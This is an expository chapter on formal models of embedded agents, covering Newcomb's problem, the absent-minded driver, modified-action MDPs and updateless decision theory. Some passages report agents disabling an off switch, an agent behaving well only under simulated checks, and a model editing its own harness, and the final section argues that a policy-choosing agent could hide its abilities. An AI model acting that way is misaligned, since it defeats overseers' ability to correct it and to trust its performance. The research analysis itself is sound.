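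*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by defining an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other particular observation earlier. If Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading, seeing the fold later guarantees that she once saw the page unfolded. The paper proves that any history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about the next observation.

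Martin and colleagues also trained simple learning programs to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid, with and without a visible path. When the shortest path was visible, a linear program with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, linear programs needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. They conclude that the path replaced part of the programs' memory.

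That experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The experimenters drew the path, so it gave the program information about the goal that the program had never had, and worked more like a signpost than a memory. The linear programs with fewer weights also had a smaller field of view. Another experiment matches the claim more closely, because each program left its own trail, which slowly faded. A program with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger one without a trail, but the effect was statistically significant at only one of the sizes tested. The programs received no reward for leaving a trail or using it.

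### An agent built from the world's own parts

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start from a world with no agent and build an agent inside it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so a patch of the grid can work as a machine. One part of the patch stores the machine's internal state, another receives input and another holds output.

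A patch's behaviour over k steps depends only on the patch and a border around it, which generally gets wider as k grows. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the border around the internal cells coincides with the input cells, the familiar model applies, with the rest of the world as a partially observable Markov decision process and the machine as a policy with a memory. They also prove that, however large n is, a machine with n internal cells can't produce every sequence of inputs and outputs, because it has at most 2ⁿ internal states.

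This construction meets two of the four difficulties, because the agent is smaller than its world and consists of the same cells. It handles damage and self-change only formally. Everything that crosses the border counts as input, so if a pattern drifts in and wrecks the machine, the pattern is an observation and the wreckage is the machine's next internal state, with no mathematical distinction between this and learning.

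The construction also doesn't supply alternatives. The grid is deterministic, so from a given start the output cells can take only one series of colours. To say that the machine could have produced another output, we have to change those cells by hand and run the grid again, which is the same cut that McCarthy and Hayes make.

Lewandowski and colleagues use the model to study learning. They define *interactivity* as the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest one that does so when given its past behaviour. It is high when the behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. For a version based on prediction errors, they prove that an agent seeking high interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning. This fits a world too big for any agent to finish learning about, but the result applies only to agents with this goal.

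### A boundary chosen for training

For language models trained to act through software, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) treats the model as the policy and everything outside its text generation as the environment. The state is the content of the *context window*, the text the model receives. An action is one complete output, which may include reasoning, a request to use a tool or a message to another agent. The environment includes the tools, the stored memory and the *harness*, the program that runs the model in a loop and controls what goes into its context.

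The next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation that comes back after action aₜ. The function f may add the new text to the context, cut old text or rewrite the whole history.

This boundary is convenient because each pair of state and action is a complete training example. Training requires a record of the model's inputs and outputs, but not of how the context was produced. The training system can therefore train the model inside harnesses whose internal workings are inaccessible. MiniMax reports that the design has worked with hundreds of harnesses.

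Treating the context as the state is convenient, but it can lead to errors in working out what the agent can do. Suppose the language model edits a file, and the harness later cuts the record of the edit from the context. The result of opening the file then depends on something missing from the state. MiniMax calls its formal model a Markov decision process, but here the context lacks the Markov property and is better described as an observation. The training method can tolerate this because it assigns rewards over the whole episode, but a calculation of reachable states or of a viability kernel would go wrong.

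The boundary also determines what counts as self-modification. MiniMax reports that its M2.7 model edits its own harness between tasks. These edits change the environment if the agent is only the text generator, just as the rover changes its environment by leaving tracks. If the agent also includes the harness, it is rewriting part of itself, including the part that controls what it will remember.

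## When the outcome depends on the policy as well as the act

In the rover's table, "charge" at (0,0) leads to (0,3) whether a careful or a reckless program picked it. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on the rule that chose the action. This assumption fails when something else in the world responds to the rule.

Suppose the rover starts the day at (0,0), and an operator reads its program before switching on the charger. If the program could ever move out from (1,2), which dooms the rover, the operator leaves the charger off. Two rovers at (0,0) can now take the same action and get different results, because of what each would do in a state that neither has reached. The transition kernel has to include the policy π:

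p(s′ | s, a, π).

The algorithm for reachable sets no longer works. It chains "charge", "out" and "out", and so includes (2,1) in the set reachable from (0,0). Each step is possible under some policy, but no single policy makes all three possible, because a rover that would take the last step never gets charged in the first.

One way to fix this is to make the state include whether the charger is on. The next state then depends only on the state and the action, but the policy now determines the starting state. The new table also allows the rover to get its charge and then go out twice, which never happens if the operator reads programs correctly.

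A more thorough repair is to include the whole policy in the state. This gives 12 × 11,664 = 139,968 states if only deterministic memoryless policies are allowed, and infinitely many if random policies are allowed too. It also leaves the rover nothing to choose, since its program is already part of the state. Whoever picks the program before the first step makes the only choice.

### Newcomb's problem

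The best-known case is a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

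Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a formula for an imperfect predictor that reads the agent's policy. If the policy takes one box with probability p, and the predictor has accuracy α, the opaque box is full with probability

(2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

With α = 0.99, this is 0.99 for an agent that always takes one box and 0.01 for an agent that always takes both.

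| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Expected payoff of always doing this |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

For either content of the box, taking both pays $1,000 more. Yet the policy of taking one box expects $979,000 more.

The two comparisons change different parts of the kernel. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it brings about, so it holds the policy fixed and changes only the act. When the agent chooses, it can no longer affect what is in the opaque box. If it thinks that box is full with probability q, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is worth 1,000 more for every q. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. A causal theorist can accept that agents who take one box end up richer,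 but reply that the predictor pays them for their disposition, which is no longer up to them.

On the policy-level reading, the act and the policy change together. This reading is clearly right for a designer who writes the agent's program before the predictor reads it. Writing a program that takes one box then causes the opaque box to be full, so causal decision theory recommends writing that program too. The dispute is over whether an agent already facing the boxes should still treat its policy as something it can choose.

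*Evidential decision theory* also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. It picks the act that would be the best news about the world, and taking one box is good evidence that the box contains a million dollars.

Modelling the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) does not settle the dispute, because each way of modelling it presupposes an answer. If the state records the contents of the box, taking both is better in every state. If the state leaves them out, "take one box" can lead to the million with probability 0.99 and "take both" with probability 0.01, which makes taking one better. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that an ordinary MDP suffices if the predictor predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. But such a model treats the contents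 as an effect of the act, which a causal theorist denies.

The predictor doesn't need to be very good. With these prizes, taking one box is the better policy at any accuracy above 50.05%.

### What trial and error teaches

Bell and colleagues study how an agent learns in such environments. They define a *Newcomblike decision process* as an MDP in which transitions and rewards may also depend on the policy. In their example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days in a trial, and other drivers don't know which days. The trial may show that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. Once drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut it off more often, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

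They consider learning programs that estimate the value of each action, usually take the one with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, the probability that the policy takes only the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5.

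Suppose the program currently takes one box 90% of the time. It earns an average of 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it starts to take both more often. This lowers p, which lowers the value of both actions, but taking both still earns 5 more than taking one. The program ends up always taking both and earning 5, although it could have earned 10 by always taking one.

Their main theorem generalises this. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is among the best available to an agent following that policy. If a program's estimates become accurate and the probability that it takes the highest-rated action approaches 1, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A program that stops exploring can settle on one box, but only because it no longer collects data on what taking both would earn.

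A ratifiable policy exists whenever transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a program may never settle on one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent must choose between two cities. Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects the agent to be. If surviving is worth 10, always choosing the same city earns 0, while tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average. Tossing the coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness. A program that gives most of its probability to the city with the higher estimate can't settle on the coin toss, because Death then waits in that city, its estimate soon falls below the other's, and the program switches.

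Programs that vary their probabilities more smoothly settled on the best policy in a variant of this problem, if they reduced their randomness slowly. But Bell and colleagues also built a three-action problem in which such programs almost surely never settle. In another problem, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. The programs kept switching between actions at longer and longer intervals. The researchers suspect that the programs never converge there, but could not prove it.

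A learner can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by estimating the value of whole policies. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that does this, and it took one box whenever doing so was the better policy. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its distinctive feature, preparing for the worst of several models, had no effect because it had only one model. The experiment shows that an agent can find the best policy by comparing policies when it knows how the environment responds to each, but the hard part for a learner is finding out those responses.

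An environment can also respond to what a policy would do after a history that never happened. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that runs a copy of the agent after each action to determine what the agent would have done if all its earlier rewards had been zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the two actions match and −1 otherwise, so it is rewarded for ignoring its past rewards. Recording those rewards in the state would not remove the dependence on the policy, because the state and the action do not determine what the agent would have done if the rewards had been zero.

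### The absent-minded driver

An agent's outcomes can also depend on its policy without a predictor, if the agent forgets. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine someone in a bar planning a late drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when the driver reaches one, they can't remember whether they have already passed another.

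Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Randomising helps because it is the driver's only chance of doing different things at the two exits. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that without this kind of forgetting, some plan without randomness is always at least as good.

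Now the driver sees an exit. Over many such trips, the driver reaches the second exit 2/3 as often as the first, so the probability that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If the driver continues with probability p from here on, the expected payoff is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4(1 − p) + p).

At p = 2/3 this is 1.6, but at p = 1/3 it is 1.8. The driver seems to have a reason to abandon the plan, even though the driver was always certain to see an exit and still has the same preferences. But a driver who reasons this way at every exit earns 1 on average, less than the 4/3 from the original plan.

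The rover can face the same problem. Suppose it arrives at (1,2) with a broken gauge and no memory. Going home at once is worth 0, going home after waiting for one measurement is worth 4, and sending back two measurements before being stranded is worth 1. The action "in" corresponds to taking the exit, and "wait" to driving on. The twelve states already have the Markov property, so adding variables to them doesn't help. The rover needs to observe its charge, or to have one bit of memory to record that it has already waited. With that bit it would no longer be absent-minded and would get 4.

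In a POMDP, the agent can use a belief as the state and carry it from one step to the next. The driver can't simply do this either, but has to work out the belief afresh from the policy, as 1/(1 + p). Changing the policy therefore also changes the belief used to evaluate the change.

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), compares several solutions proposed by economists and computer scientists. The solutions differ mainly in their assumptions about what the driver can change on seeing an exit.

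| Assumption at an exit | Stable probability of continuing | Average payoff of that policy |
|---|---|---|
| the driver can change only the present action | 2/3 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| the driver reconsiders only at the first exit | 2/3 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| the driver will do the same at any later exit | 4/9 | 32/27 ≈ 1.19 |

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) defend the assumption in the first row and deny that there is any paradox. If the driver treats the probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed at 2/3, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

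Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption plausible but not compelling. A driver who changes course now has no obvious reason to expect to act differently in an identical situation. The defence also fails for a driver who can't randomise. His best plan is always to continue, and under that plan he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit. Exiting now therefore seems worth 2 and continuing 1, even with the other action held fixed.

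The economist Itzhak Gilboa went further and treated the driver as two agents, with chance deciding which of them reaches the first exit. This model also gives 2/3 if both agents follow the same policy. But one agent could always exit while the other always continues, which earns 2 on average. A single absent-minded driver can't do that, so the two-agent game is not quite the same problem.

The probability of 0.6 is also open to dispute. It counts trips that reach both exits twice, because the driver thinks "I see an exit" twice on those trips. One can instead give each complete trip its original probability and divide it equally among the exits reached on that trip. The probability of being at the first exit is then 2/3, and the plan's expected payoff stays at 4/3 when the driver sees an exit.

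This second method can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a traveller passes one exit or two, and at each exit someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-exit route and loses $1 on the other. A traveller who gives each route probability 1/2 and looks at each bet separately will always accept. The traveller then loses 45 cents on average, because the two-exit route includes two losing bets.

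*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) matches each way of forming beliefs with a kind of reasoning. An agent that counts every occasion should reason causally, holding its other actions fixed. An agent that divides each trip's probability should reason evidentially, assuming that it acts the same way whenever it is in the same situation. The second kind of traveller would refuse the losing bet, because it would expect that accepting once means accepting twice. Under either combination, the agent has no reason to depart from the best plan made in advance.

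The plan is optimal by construction, so no policy earns more than 4/3. The disagreement is about whether reasoning at the exit can support the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to it "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but have no firm view on how to resolve the conflict. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) argues that the driver's story is not contradictory in itself, and that one should distinguish it from its formal models.

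The problem matters for software because many copies of one program can act without sharing information. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones and is meant to learn what users like. If every copy follows the same rule without randomness, they all show the same content and learn little. Here a single decision rule governs several decisions, which is how *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) defines absent-mindedness.

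The driver's payoff was a polynomial in p, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a strong equivalence between decision problems with forgetful agents and maximising polynomials over sets of probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. This holds even if the agent can't tell any of its decisions apart and never makes more than three. A fast algorithm does exist for agents with perfect memory.

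### When someone changes the agent's actions

A supervisor may override an agent's choice, or a damaged motor may carry out the wrong command. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, represent this by adding a function to an MDP,

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a *modified-action MDP*. In an ordinary MDP, this function simply equals π(a | s).

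Suppose the rover at (0,3) can stay at the dock for a reward of 1 or go out to (1,2). From (1,2) it can go in for a reward of 0 or out to position 2 for a reward of 5, and either move ends the trip. A supervisor replaces "out" at (1,2) with "in" whenever the policy picks "out" there with a probability above 1/2. Even among rovers that have already learned what every executed action leads to, behaviour depends on the learning rule.

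- **Q-learning** values an action by assuming that the agent will carry out the best action at the next step. It expects to earn 5, leaves the dock, gets turned back and earns 0.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes that the agent will carry out whatever its policy picks next, and so makes the same mistake.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that was really carried out. It learns that trips end with "in", so it stays at the dock and earns 1. At (1,2), however, it would still pick "out", because it ignores changes to its present action.
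- **Direct reward maximisation** tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn most. It leaves the dock and picks "out" with a probability of exactly 1/2, which the supervisor permits, and earns 2.5 on average.

Langlois and Everitt prove the general versions of these results. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to a policy that would be optimal if nobody changed the agent's actions, provided they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution, but if one exists, the method converges to it.

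They also trained agents in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
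| an evolutionary method that maximises reward | yes | no |

No method did well in both tests. An agent that ignores changes to its actions has no reason to resist a supervisor, but it also has no reason to avoid damaging itself. In a third test, a supervisor used a simulation to check on the agent. The evolutionary method learned to behave well only in the simulation, while the agents that ignored the supervisor misbehaved openly. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer open misbehaviour, because it shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

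A modeller can sometimes get the desired response by redefining the action. If the supervisor replaces every "out" at (1,2) with "in", the modeller can treat the rover's command as the action and record (0,1) as its result. The override is then an ordinary transition, and Q-learning accounts for it. The modeller could likewise treat the whisky's effects as transitions and the off switch as a change to the agent's actions, which would make Q-learning behave well in both worlds. McCarthy and Hayes faced the same choice between commands and movements when they asked where to disconnect a machine from its outputs.

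In the rover example, this method would need infinitely many actions, because the supervisor responds to a probability and each "action" would have to be a whole set of probabilities at (1,2). Langlois and Everitt point out that no such translation exists if the supervisor's decision depends on what the policy would do in other states. *Discovering Agents* (2022) instead keeps the decision and the action carried out as separate variables, so the supervisor's influence stays visible in the model.

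### Agents that rewrite their own policy

The whisky changes how the agent will act later without changing its program. An agent may also be able to replace the program itself. Suppose the rover can install new software at the dock, and one available program makes it move out whenever it can. Installing that program at (0,3) leaves the position and charge unchanged, so the installation is harmless according to the twelve-state model. The rover is still in the viability kernel, although the new program will certainly strand it.

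The model can represent the danger if each state includes the installed program and installing software is an action that changes it. Including every deterministic memoryless policy for moving and charging again takes 139,968 states. The modeller must also decide what determines the installation. If the installed program does, each state has only one possible next state, so the model contains no alternatives. If something outside the program does, that part of the agent is still missing from the state.

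Piccione and Rubinstein use self-replacement to test the absent-minded driver. Suppose the driver runs a program at each exit to get a probability of continuing. The program then offers a choice between following its advice and replacing the program with a rule that continues with some other probability from then on. If the program advises 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, the earlier calculation gives 1.6 for keeping the program and 1.8 for replacing it. The calculation therefore favours replacement, although one might think a rational program should never recommend its own replacement.

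Only a program of continuing with probability 4/9 passes this test for every alternative, and it yields a lower expected payoff than the program that fails. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to devise another test that this program fails. An agent's approval of its own policy is therefore poor evidence that the policy is best.

### Choosing a whole decision rule

*Updateless decision theory* avoids these conflicts by evaluating complete policies from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet observed anything. It picks the policy π with the highest expected utility,

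Σₓ P(x | π) · U(x),

where x runs over the possible histories and U(x) is the value of each. The agent then does whatever the chosen policy prescribes for the situation it is in, without evaluating the policy again.

Under this rule, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since 990,000 is more than 11,000. The agent tosses a coin in Death in Damascus, and the absent-minded driver continues with probability 2/3. If the operator checks the rover's program before charging it, the rule excludes any program under which the rover could go out from (1,2), unless the rover can do better without a charge.

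A similar idea appears in Cartesian world models, where a *structural agent* chooses its entire *decide* function, which maps internal states to actions, whereas an ordinary agent chooses one action at a time. With ten internal states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 such functions. An updateless agent can be seen as a structural agent that cares about what happens in the environment.

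The formula requires P(x | π) for every policy, including those the agent will never adopt. In the examples, the modeller supplies these probabilities by describing the predictor. If a model includes only the ordinary causal effects of the agent's actions, choosing a whole policy gives the same behaviour as choosing single actions. The behaviour can differ only if the model also specifies what else in the world would be different if the agent had a different decision rule. How to construct such a model is an open problem.

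This is difficult when there are copies of the agent. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Demski and Garrabrant say that in such problems the world contains several pieces that are approximately the agent. They mention the idea of treating exact copies as fully under the agent's control, but this doesn't settle how to treat a program that is merely similar.

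*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent learn these connections. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so a decision to cooperate becomes evidence that similar agents will cooperate too. The researchers prove that the agents' behaviour approaches a form of equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as its own beliefs allow. The proof assumes that the true world, including the agent, is among the hypotheses the agent starts with. This approach is evidential, so a causal theorist would object for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem.

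Choosing a rule can also give an agent unwelcome influence over which questions it receives. People ask a system the questions they think it can answer. An agent that chooses its whole *decide* function to score well on those questions therefore has a reason to pick one that hides its abilities, so that people ask it only easy questions.

An agent can benefit from choosing a rule only if it will follow that rule. A designer can install a program that takes one box, but Professor Procrastinate can't count on following the rule "accept and write the review".
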